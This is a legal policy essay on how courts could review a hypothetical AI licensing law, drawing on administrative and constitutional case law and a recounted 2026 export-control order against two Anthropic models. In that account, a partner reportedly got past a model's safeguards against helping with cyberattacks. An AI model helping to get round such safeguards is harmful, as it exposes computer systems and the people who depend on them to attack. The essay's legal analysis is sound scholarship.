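CASA dealt only with injunctions. According to the passage quoted in Notice & Comment, the justices did not resolve whether the APA lets courts "vacate federal agency action", which means cancelling it so that it no longer binds anyone. Sohoni (2026), in the Stanford Law Review, lists other ways to get broad relief that the decision left open, including class actions and suits by states or associations.

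The scope of a stay under section 705 is also unsettled. Just Security argues that a stay must protect everyone because it postpones the effective date of the action itself. The text supports that reading, since a regulation cannot easily have one effective date for a plaintiff and another for everyone else. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports that courts have continued to grant such stays. Dlugoleski (2026) cites a Ninth Circuit decision that took guidance from CASA on how far a section 705 stay should reach.

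Broad relief has become less common but has not disappeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in roughly the first five months of President Trump's second term, before the CASA ruling, and 16 new ones in the following year. It notes that CASA may not be the only cause, because the President also issued fewer executive orders. In September 2026 the Supreme Court left a nationwide injunction in place in *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026), a dispute about rules for mailed ballots.

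The Supreme Court may soon decide whether the APA lets courts cancel an unlawful rule for everyone. The government asked it to do so on October 14, 2026, in a case about a rule on surprise medical bills, according to the Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). The government wants to limit relief to the people or groups that sued, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026). Ronald Levin, a law professor quoted in that article, responds that canceling an unlawful rule is sometimes the only sensible solution.

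This dispute would matter little for an order that binds only Pellworth, because a court that lifts the order for Pellworth has lifted it completely. It would matter if the order forbade everyone to run the model. Relief for Pellworth alone might be worthless, since the company could offer its model but its cloud partners and customers could not lawfully use it. Pellworth could argue that it needs relief that protects them too, and under CASA a court may grant relief that helps outsiders when the plaintiff cannot get complete relief otherwise.

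The dispute would matter even more if Congress widened part (a) to cover the office's regulations. If Pellworth persuaded the D.C. Circuit that the danger threshold was unlawful, but the judgment protected only Pellworth, the office could keep applying the threshold to developers that had not petitioned. Part (b)'s 30-day deadline might have passed for all of them, so every developer would have to file its own petition as a precaution. Part (c) lets the court "set aside" an order, the same words that are in dispute under the APA, so a drafter should state whether a judgment cancels the order or regulation for everyone. Because only one court would hear these cases, nationwide rulings could not conflict, which removes one of the main objections to broad relief.

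### Permitting bills that limit remedies

Congress has recently considered limits on court remedies in cases about construction projects. The SPEED Act would amend the National Environmental Policy Act, the law on environmental studies at issue in the Utah railroad case. The House passed the bill on December 18, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, 2026). Heatmap's *The House Just Passed Permitting Reform. Now Comes the Hard Part* reported a vote of 221 to 196 and near-certain opposition in the Senate.

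A court that found a flaw in the agency's study could only send the study back to the agency. The House Committee on Natural Resources explains that courts would lose the power to cancel or enjoin the agency's action over the flaw. The approval would stay in effect during the 180 days the agency had to fix the study, according to JD Supra's *SPEED Act Passes House*.

IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* reads the bill as limiting only final remedies, so a judge could still halt a project with a preliminary injunction. On that reading, the bill does the opposite of part (d), which bans interim relief but doesn't limit the final remedy. Interim relief exists to protect whatever a court might order at the end, so a judge who could never stop a pipeline in the final judgment would have trouble justifying an order to stop it in the meantime. IFP also discusses a milder option, in which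 courts would normally leave the approval in place but could cancel it in exceptional cases.

Anyone drafting an AI licensing law should be careful about copying the SPEED Act's main rule. The rule keeps an agency's decision in effect while the agency corrects it, which helps a builder whose project the agency has approved but would hurt Pellworth, whose model the office has switched off. If Pellworth won in mid-December because the office had ignored an important objection, the model would stay off until June while the office wrote a better explanation.

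Another part of the bill would help permit holders directly by requiring "clear and convincing evidence" before an agency revoked a permit, along with notice to the holder and court review, Legal Planet (2025) reports. According to the bill's text on Bill Sponsor, that review would go to the court of appeals for the project's location. Legal Planet doubts that these limits would restrain an administration determined to pull permits, because officials could invoke the bill's exceptions.

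For AI licenses, that burden of proof would suit a revocation based on past conduct, such as a developer's false test reports, which the office can prove with documents, but not an emergency order based on a forecast. If the office estimated that a model would likely score between 15 and 30 break-ins, it could hardly show by clear and convincing evidence that the model would exceed the limit of 20, and it would have to leave the model running until someone used it in an attack.

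## Clauses that bar review altogether

Part (f) bars all courts from reviewing any action by the licensing office except license denials and shutdown orders. For example, the office could demand a copy of Pellworth's model weights, and no court could review the demand.

A more cautious drafter might replace the specimen clause with one sentence: "No court may review an order or any other action under this Act." Pellworth could not then challenge even the shutdown order.

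### Congress's power over the courts

The Constitution creates only the Supreme Court and lets Congress decide whether to have lower federal courts. The Supreme Court concluded in Sheldon v. Sill (1850) that Congress may therefore withhold from the lower courts some cases that the Constitution would allow them to hear.

Congress may also make "exceptions" to the Supreme Court's power to hear appeals. In 1868 it repealed the law that had let William McCardle appeal to the Court, after the justices had heard his case but before they ruled. The army was holding McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, over articles attacking the military government of the postwar South. In Ex parte McCardle (1869) the Court dismissed the case, though it noted that the repeal had not removed every way for a prisoner to bring a case before it.

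In United States v. Klein (1872), the Supreme Court set a limit on Congress's power to bar review. Congress had told the courts to treat a presidential pardon as proof that a claimant had supported the Confederacy, and to dismiss the claimant's suit over seized property. The Court refused because Congress was telling judges how to decide cases rather than limiting which cases they could hear.

Scholars still disagree about whether there are other limits. Some find none in the constitutional text and would rely on political restraint. Henry Hart, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1953 that Congress may not make exceptions that destroy the Supreme Court's essential role. Others argue that due process requires some court to be able to decide whether the government took a person's property lawfully. A traditional answer is that state courts stay open when Congress closes the federal ones. That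 would not help Pellworth, because part (f) closes the state courts too, and state courts generally cannot give orders to federal officials.

In Boumediene v. Bush (2008), a case about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a bar on review. It relied on the Constitution's protection of habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging imprisonment. A company cannot use that procedure to challenge an order to switch off its software. The Court has not settled whether Congress may bar every court from hearing other constitutional claims. It usually avoids the question by reading such bars narrowly.

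### How judges narrow a bar

Judges presume that Congress wants courts to review what agencies do. The classic modern case is Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner (1967), in which drug companies challenged a labeling rule before the government had enforced it. The APA makes two exceptions, one for when a statute precludes review and one for when the law leaves a matter so completely to an agency's discretion that a court has no standard to apply.

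A statute can overcome the presumption of judicial review without expressly barring review. In Block v. Community Nutrition Institute (1984), the Supreme Court inferred that consumers could not sue over federal milk-price orders, because Congress had given milk dealers a detailed procedure for contesting the orders but had not mentioned consumers. When a statute does expressly bar review, the parties usually argue about exactly what the bar covers.

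William Robison, a conscientious objector, had done civilian work instead of military service. The Veterans' Administration refused him education benefits because the statute reserved them for people who had served on active duty. Another provision made the agency's decisions on "any question of law or fact" under the benefits laws final and barred courts from reviewing them. In Johnson v. Robison (1974), the Supreme Court still considered his claim that the exclusion was unconstitutional, because he was challenging a choice by Congress rather than a decision the agency had made under the statute. He lost on the merits. By the same reasoning, Pellworth could probably challenge the AI Act itself even under the total bar, which covers only action "under this Act".

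Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians (1986) involved a Medicare regulation that set lower payments for some family doctors than for others providing similar services. Congress had sent disputes about the amount of a payment to hearings run by private insurers, with no appeal to a court. The Supreme Court let the doctors sue because they were contesting the method of calculation, which those hearings did not cover. If an AI law barred review only of "license determinations", Pellworth could use this case to challenge the regulation that set the danger threshold. That challenge would be much harder under part (f), because "any other action" plainly includes a regulation.

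Webster v. Doe (1988) concerned an electronics technician whom the Central Intelligence Agency dismissed after he told it he was gay. The statute let the agency's director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it advisable. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that the technician could still bring constitutional claims. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims, because closing every court to them would raise a serious constitutional question. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed that it would, because in his view the Constitution already leaves some violations for the other branches to correct.

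Unlike part (a), part (f) does not mention constitutional challenges, so Pellworth could rely on Webster to challenge it. If the office licensed a model on condition that it never criticize the President, Pellworth could probably take a free speech claim to a district court.

The closest precedent for AI is Ralls v. CFIUS (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. By statute, the President's actions and findings in these cases "shall not be subject to judicial review". The D.C. Circuit accepted that it could not question Obama's conclusion about the security risk. But it held that the bar did not cover a claim that the government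 had taken Ralls's property without a fair process, and Ralls won that claim.

That precedent binds D.C. Circuit panels and trial judges in Washington, so under the total bar Pellworth could probably argue that the office never told it about the tests, but not that the office misread them. If it won, the company would get a chance to answer the evidence, but the model might stay off throughout.

### Bars that held

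The Supreme Court enforced an express bar in Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial (1991). The Federal Reserve Board had accused MCorp, a bankrupt bank holding company, of failing to support its banks, and MCorp asked a court to stop the proceedings. The banking law later applied in Burgess barred courts from doing so. MCorp argued that the Board had exceeded its powers, but the justices said a court of appeals could consider that argument once the Board issued a final order.

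Pankajkumar Patel checked a box on a driver's license form stating that he was a U.S. citizen. When he later applied for permanent residence, he said he had done it by mistake, but an immigration judge did not believe him. Congress had barred courts from reviewing "any judgment regarding the granting of relief" of this kind, though they could still review constitutional and legal questions. In Patel v. Garland (2022), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that "any judgment" includes findings of fact. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the government could now deport someone because of an obvious factual error that no court could correct. If an AI law barred review of "any judgment regarding the risk of a model", Pellworth might have no remedy even if the office had tested the wrong model.

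Congress can also end a lawsuit that has already started. David Patchak sued over the government's decision to hold land near his Michigan home in trust for a tribe that planned a casino. While the case was pending, Congress passed a law requiring federal courts to dismiss any suit about that land. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in Patchak v. Zinke (2018), but no opinion had a majority. Four justices regarded the law as an ordinary limit on jurisdiction, and two relied on the government's immunity from suit. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought Congress had decided one man's case. A law ordering courts to dismiss Pellworth's petition would be open to the same objection.

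All three bars were narrower than the total bar. MCorp could appeal later, Patel could still raise legal and constitutional arguments, and Patchak's original claim was that officials had misread a statute. None of these rulings shows that Congress may bar every court from hearing a constitutional claim.

The total bar would also cause a problem when the government itself needed a court. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* describes the Justice Department asking a district court to enforce a CFIUS order. If Pellworth kept its model running, the office would similarly have to ask a judge for an injunction or a fine, and the company would reply that no court had ever been open to it. Yakus would be a poor answer to that argument, because the meat dealers in that case had a special court. In a criminal case, Pellworth could also rely on Mendoza-Lopez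 because, like the two deported men, it would have had no chance of court review.

### Claims that an agency acted wholly outside its powers

Courts have long heard a small class of claims that no review statute authorizes. In Leedom v. Kyne (1958), the National Labor Relations Board had put nine nonprofessional employees into a bargaining unit with 233 professionals without first letting the professionals vote, which the statute required. The labor law gave the professionals no way to appeal, but the Supreme Court allowed a district court to set the decision aside because the Board had done something Congress had expressly forbidden. Lawyers call such claims *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

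In NRC v. Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) made it harder to bring ultra vires claims, which allege that an agency exceeded its legal power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas and Fasken, a landowning business, objected that the Commission had no power to grant the license. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* explains that their challenge first failed because they were not parties to the licensing proceeding. They then argued that they could bring an ultra vires claim without having been parties.

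Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, answered that a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Even then, the claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way to obtain judicial review or has ruled out all other forms of review. Texas and Fasken could have asked a court to review the Commission's refusal to let them take part. Kavanaugh called their argument a "Hail Mary pass", a phrase from an opinion he had written as a D.C. Circuit judge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*.

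Suppose the AI Act forbade the office to regulate models below a stated size, and the office imposed conditions on a smaller one. Pellworth could point to a specific prohibition, but the government would probably win by arguing that part (f) bars every other route to review. If the office had only read the words "materially help" too broadly, Pellworth would have no ultra vires claim.

It is harder to predict how a court would treat the total bar. The ruling in NRC v. Texas concerned statutes that allow some review and bar the rest, while the total bar allows none. Pellworth would argue that this puts it in the same position as the professionals in Leedom v. Kyne. The government would rely on the plain words "no court". A judge who wanted to avoid the constitutional question would have good reason to side with Pellworth.

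### The order against two Anthropic models

Congress can also bar most challenges without mentioning courts. *Administrative procedure* (2024), 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts most of the Commerce Department's export control work from the APA, including its chapter on judicial review and its rules on hearings, licenses and public comment. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 had already exempted the department from APA review and was the only major export control statute to do so.

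On Friday, June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., the AI developer Anthropic received a letter from the department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

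The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarizes the government's case as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

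The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

The government eased the restriction in stages. On June 26 it cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organizations, Stratfor reports. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, though *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the date as June 30. The model had been offline for about two and a half weeks and returned with tighter safeguards after private negotiations.

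### What a court could have reviewed

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued over the letter in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, though Anthropic itself did not. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order cut them off directly. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in a fast-moving market has difficulty catching up.

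According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint alleges violations of the export control statute, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most economic sanctions. The APA claim has an obvious weakness, which is the exemption from APA review in section 4821. Legion could answer that the exemption covers only work done under the export control statute, and that letting someone type questions into a model is not an export. But if that answer succeeded, almost any argument that the department had exceeded its powers would restore the full APA review that Congress removed.

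There is a good argument that access to Fable is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user gets replies to prompts but never receives the weights or source code. The department's rules do not treat potential access to technology as a release of it, and they have classified cloud computing as a service outside export control. The department could respond that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But someone can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough. He still considers the government's legal theory plausible,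 partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

In an ordinary APA suit after Loper Bright, a judge would look for the best reading of "export", and Legion would have a fair chance. The judge could also ask why the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses tied to certain countries, including Russia and China, to justify a restriction on every foreign national. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter did not explain which military uses the models served. The judge would probably find that omission hard to excuse.

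Without APA review, Legion would need an ultra vires claim, which takes more than a good reading of the statute. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected two such claims against export controls. FedEx objected to the department's view that a carrier can be liable for unknowingly helping an illegal export. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that the department could not put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. In both cases the judges asked whether the department had clearly violated the statute.

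Legion also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser writes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down President Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine is a poor fit for an ultra vires claim, which requires a specific prohibition rather than a missing authorization. Legion can name one prohibition, a rule that protects "informational materials" from control, but that rule is part of the sanctions law, and the letter relied on export control law.

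Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, so under Webster a court could still have heard Anthropic argue that the order punished it for earlier disagreements with the government. The table compares this kind of exemption with the two bars.

| Pellworth's claim | Part (f), against a license condition | Total bar, against a shutdown order | Exemption like section 4821, against a shutdown order |
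|---|---|---|---|
| The office got the facts wrong | No review | No review | No review |
| The office misread the Act | No review | Probably no review | Only for a clear violation |
| The office broke a specific prohibition in the Act | Probably no review | Disputed | District court |
| The office violated Pellworth's constitutional rights | Probably district court | Probably district court | District court |
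| The Act itself is unconstitutional | D.C. Circuit, under part (a) | Probably district court | District court |

Fable returned about a week after Legion sued. The government could then say there was nothing left to decide, and Legion would have to argue that the department might send another letter. An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before any court rules on its legality, whatever the review clause provides. Only quick interim relief could have made much difference, and part (d) would forbid it.

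### Discretion or a day in court

The June order started an argument about whether the United States already had a licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst version of such a system, because the government acted after release and without a published standard. Events at OpenAI supported that view. On June 26 the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign that the policy applied to companies other than Anthropic.

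OpenAI received a request, not an order, so it would have had little to challenge under either the ordinary APA or the specimen clause.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended this flexibility before a House committee in July. A letter of this kind does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, so the government can send one quickly. Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process.

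Speed is a good reason to let officials act before a judge has looked at the evidence, but it does not explain why no judge should look afterwards. Kessler's remark about tools is more worrying, because a threat works better when nobody can test in court whether the government may carry it out.

Critics with different politics want Congress to provide access to the courts. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes a drug-style approval system for AI. He still prefers one to the present arrangement, which he calls "essentially undisputable", because a statutory system would at least provide public reasons and a right to appeal. Anthropic has also asked for a statutory process, although it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

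Rasser offers the most detailed design. A new agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim of danger and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written determination, supported by independent validation, within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and courts would review the result. Rasser admits that the existing federal testing center, with roughly 30 staff, could not do this work. If Congress underfunded the new agency, a justified order might lapse only because the testers ran out of time. The written determination is still valuable because officials who know that a judge will read their reasons have to work them out first, even if the developer never sues.

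The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily. It calls for disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override, regardless of the authority used. The specimen clause does not meet that condition because it covers only actions under the AI Act. An official who did not want to defend a shutdown order in the D.C. Circuit could send Pellworth an export control letter instead, and section 4821 would keep most of the dispute out of court. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this for imminent catastrophic risks by making its own procedure the only one available. A drafter could add a similar sentence to the specimen clause, so that the same court reviews any federal order restricting an AI model on safety or security grounds, whatever law it is issued under.

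## What free speech and due process require of the clause

Better wording can fix many of the specimen clause's problems, but Congress cannot remove constitutional limits. The First Amendment restricts laws that require permission to speak. The Fifth Amendment requires due process, meaning a fair procedure, when the federal government takes someone's property. The Seventh Amendment gives people a right to a jury in many civil cases about money. The parts of the clause most at risk under these amendments are (c), on deference, and (d), on stays, but (b) and (f) also raise problems.

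### The film that Maryland would have approved

A law that forbids speech until an official approves it is a prior restraint, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the early 1960s Maryland required a license from its Board of Censors for nearly every film. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the Board. The state admitted that the Board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the licensing procedure put too much protected speech at risk.

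Justice William Brennan wrote that a state may make exhibitors submit films in advance if the procedure includes these safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the license or go to court to stop the showing. Until the court rules, any restraint may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
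- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of them. The exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judges, and the film stayed off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long review took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Brennan contrasted this with a New York law on obscene books, which required a hearing within a day after the parties had stated their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing.

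If Freedman applied in full, it would invalidate most of the specimen clause. Part (b) requires Pellworth to start the case, and part (c) requires it to show that the office was unreasonable. Under part (d), the model would stay shut down for about seven months, longer than the film was held back in Maryland. Pellworth could also argue that a shutdown order does not preserve the status quo, because the model was running when the order arrived. That argument would not work against the license denial, since the larger model does not exist yet.

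Freedman never applied for a license, but the justices let him challenge the whole licensing system in his defense. A developer charged with training a model without a license could try the same defense. Part (e), which protects only orders, would not clearly prevent this.

### Licenses that do not judge content

Later cases made these requirements much easier to meet when officials are not judging what someone says. In 1986 Dallas began licensing adult bookstores, theaters and similar businesses. The police chief had 30 days to act on an application, but he could not approve it until city inspectors had finished, and they had no deadline. In FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), six Supreme Court justices found the license requirement invalid for businesses engaged in protected speech.

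Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three of the six, required a time limit for officials and prompt court review. She did not require the city to go to court or carry the burden of proof, because Dallas was checking applicants' general qualifications, not the content of their books. A business that needs a license to exist also has a strong reason to sue, whereas a theater might drop one film rather than sue. The other three justices would have kept all of the Freedman safeguards.

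Pellworth has as much reason to sue as any bookstore, so under O'Connor's approach the office probably would not have to bring every case. But the specimen clause sets no deadline for deciding an application, and part (f) appears to bar a lawsuit over delay. If a license for an AI model is a license to speak, these two features together are the clause's clearest First Amendment defect. They are also the easiest to fix, by adding a deadline for the office and a right to petition when the office misses it.

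In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that wanted to legalize marijuana challenged a permit rule for park events of more than 50 people. The rule applied equally to picnics and soccer games, and none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what anyone would say. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such a system doesn't need the Freedman procedures, but does need standards specific enough to guide officials and make court review effective. Chicago could refuse a permit for an event that posed an unreasonable danger to health or safety, which suggests that an AI office with a similar purpose could use a similar standard.

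City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts (2004) addressed how quickly courts must review licensing decisions. A Colorado store that sold adult books sued the city instead of applying for a license. The city argued that it had to offer only prompt access to a court, but the Supreme Court required a prompt court decision as well, because slow judges can delay a license just as slow officials can. The Court still ruled for the city. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that ordinary court procedures are fast enough when the licensing criteria are neutral and objective, such as the applicant's age, unpaid taxes and recent convictions.

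Breyer relied on judges' ability to speed up a case and prevent serious harm to speech while it was pending. The bookstore stayed open throughout the lawsuit. Part (d) would take away the D.C. Circuit's most useful means of preventing that harm, so the government could not rely fully on Littleton to defend it. The AI office's criteria would also be much harder to apply than a check for unpaid taxes, because forecasting how many break-ins an untrained model will complete leaves officials a lot of discretion.

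### Code, weights, training and outputs

The free speech requirements apply only if the First Amendment protects AI models. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software in general is speech, and the answer may differ from one part of an AI system to another.

The case for protection is strongest for source code, the text that programmers write. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, to get an export license before publishing an encryption program online. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that the license rules were a prior restraint that lacked the Freedman safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion is not precedent. Other appeals courts have treated code as at least partly expressive, but have often upheld laws aimed at what the code does.

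Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this distinction to licensing. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, because no one reads trillions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and builders but also specify fire exits, which a city can regulate.

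A developer would answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so regulators cannot separate its expression from its machinery. Mark and Scher acknowledge this objection, and Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983) supports it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A government that controls paper can control the press, even though blank paper expresses nothing.

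The objection is convincing for a model that answers questions about politics or medicine. It is weaker for a model that breaks into a power company's computers on its own, because the break-in does harm even if no one reads the model's output. The same model may do both, so neither example settles whether the objection holds for that model.

The government has its best argument when it regulates training by the amount of computing power, because such a rule treats a weather model and a chatbot alike. A court might still count stopping a training run as a burden on speech, since it prevents the model from producing anything, but the rule would apply regardless of what the model might output.

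Outputs also raise the question of whose speech they are. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model rights, but expect them to protect a person who uses a model to write. They also point to readers' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, without holding that the foreign government had a right to send it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give.

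Others prefer a case-by-case approach. At a September 2026 panel discussion (NetCaucus, 2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of the choices developers make are expressive, but rejected the idea that everything about a chatbot is speech, or that nothing is. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a social media case, that a company's rights might be weaker if it left decisions about content to an AI tool than if people made them.

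Trial courts have begun to consider the question, though not yet in a licensing case. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. The federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. In Kohls v. Bonta (2025), a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive digitally altered election content on First Amendment grounds. These rulings can be reconciled, because a person had made and posted the videos at issue in California.

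A ruling in either of two other pending cases could help decide whether Pellworth can raise a free speech claim at all, though neither case involves a license. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University. In the other case, Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Minnesota ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Masnick (2026), writing on the blog Techdirt, strongly dislikes such apps but considers the ban far too broad.

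### What each answer does to parts (c) and (d)

A judge may well avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies by assuming that it does and asking whether the law satisfies it, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. The answer would then depend largely on how the office decides that a model is dangerous.

Mark and Scher accept that a court could see it as regulation of content if the office refused licenses to models that accurately answer questions about making a virus more contagious. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a difficult standard called strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid certain training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. The case shows that a serious but uncertain danger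 can justify a limit on speech. But it concerned a criminal ban, not a licensing system, so it does not exempt an office from the Freedman safeguards.

A test that counts completed break-ins looks more like regulation of conduct. Pellworth could still call it a restriction on content, because the model works by writing text and code. The government would reply that the office measures only whether the break-in succeeds, not what the text expresses. The government would probably win that point, particularly if the office ran the tests automatically and never considered any opinions in the model's output.

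| How a court sees the license | Part (c): deferential review on the record | Part (d): no stay before judgment |
|---|---|---|
| It does not restrict speech | No First Amendment problem | No First Amendment problem |
| It restricts speech, but the criteria ignore content | Probably valid if the Act gives the office clear standards | At risk in a case that lasts for months |
| It restricts speech because of content | Probably invalid, because the government must carry the burden of proof | Probably invalid, because any restraint must be brief and fixed |

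A drafter who expects some speech claims can still keep some deference. Part (c) could provide that, when an order restricts protected speech, the office has the burden of proof and the court decides the constitutional questions for itself. The court could still defer to the office's findings of fact, such as whether there were 14 completed break-ins or 6.

The ban on stays in part (d) would be much easier to defend if it lasted only 10 or 14 days. If an order is content-based, the drafter should also have the restraint lapse unless the office wins a ruling by a fixed date. Mark and Scher warn that courts would treat an outright ban on publishing AI research more harshly than licensing. The government would probably have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

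### When a license becomes property

Due process applies even if an AI model is not speech, but only when the government takes away a person's life, liberty or property. The leading case on what counts as property is Board of Regents v. Roth (1972). A Wisconsin state university had hired David Roth for one year and chose not to renew his contract. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing, because a benefit is property only if a person has "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and his contract gave him no claim to a second year.

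A company that already holds a license has a stronger due process claim than Roth did. In Bell v. Burson (1971), Georgia suspended the driver's licenses of uninsured motorists after an accident unless they posted security for the possible damages, without first letting them show that they were not at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state must first hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver would have to pay damages. Pellworth's license to run its current model is worth far more than a driver's license, and its weights and computers are property too. A court would almost certainly find that due process applies to the shutdown order.

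It is less clear that due process applies to the license denial. If the Act says that the office "shall" license every model below the danger threshold, Pellworth can claim a right to a license once it meets that test. If the office "may" grant a license when it thinks best, Pellworth, like Roth, can only hope for a favorable decision. In 1986 the Supreme Court said it had never held that applicants for a benefit have a protected entitlement, though lower courts have sometimes found one where officials have little discretion. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, but they warn that money already spent on development could encourage a court to find one.

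Mark and Scher suggest issuing licenses that expire, so that a developer never acquires an indefinite entitlement. This would help the government less than it seems, because under section 558(c) of the APA, a license for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. The same provision normally requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a license. It makes exceptions for willful violations and for public health, interest or safety, and the office would surely invoke the safety exception. Congress could exempt AI licenses from section 558(c), but the Constitution would still apply to them.

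### How much process, and how soon

Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) sets the test for how much process is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports, without first giving him an in-person hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the importance of what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

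Eldridge lost, even though recipients whose benefits were cut off had to wait more than a year for a hearing and decision. The Court thought that doctors' written reports were fairly reliable evidence, that Eldridge could respond to them in writing before his payments stopped, and that he would get full back pay if he eventually won.

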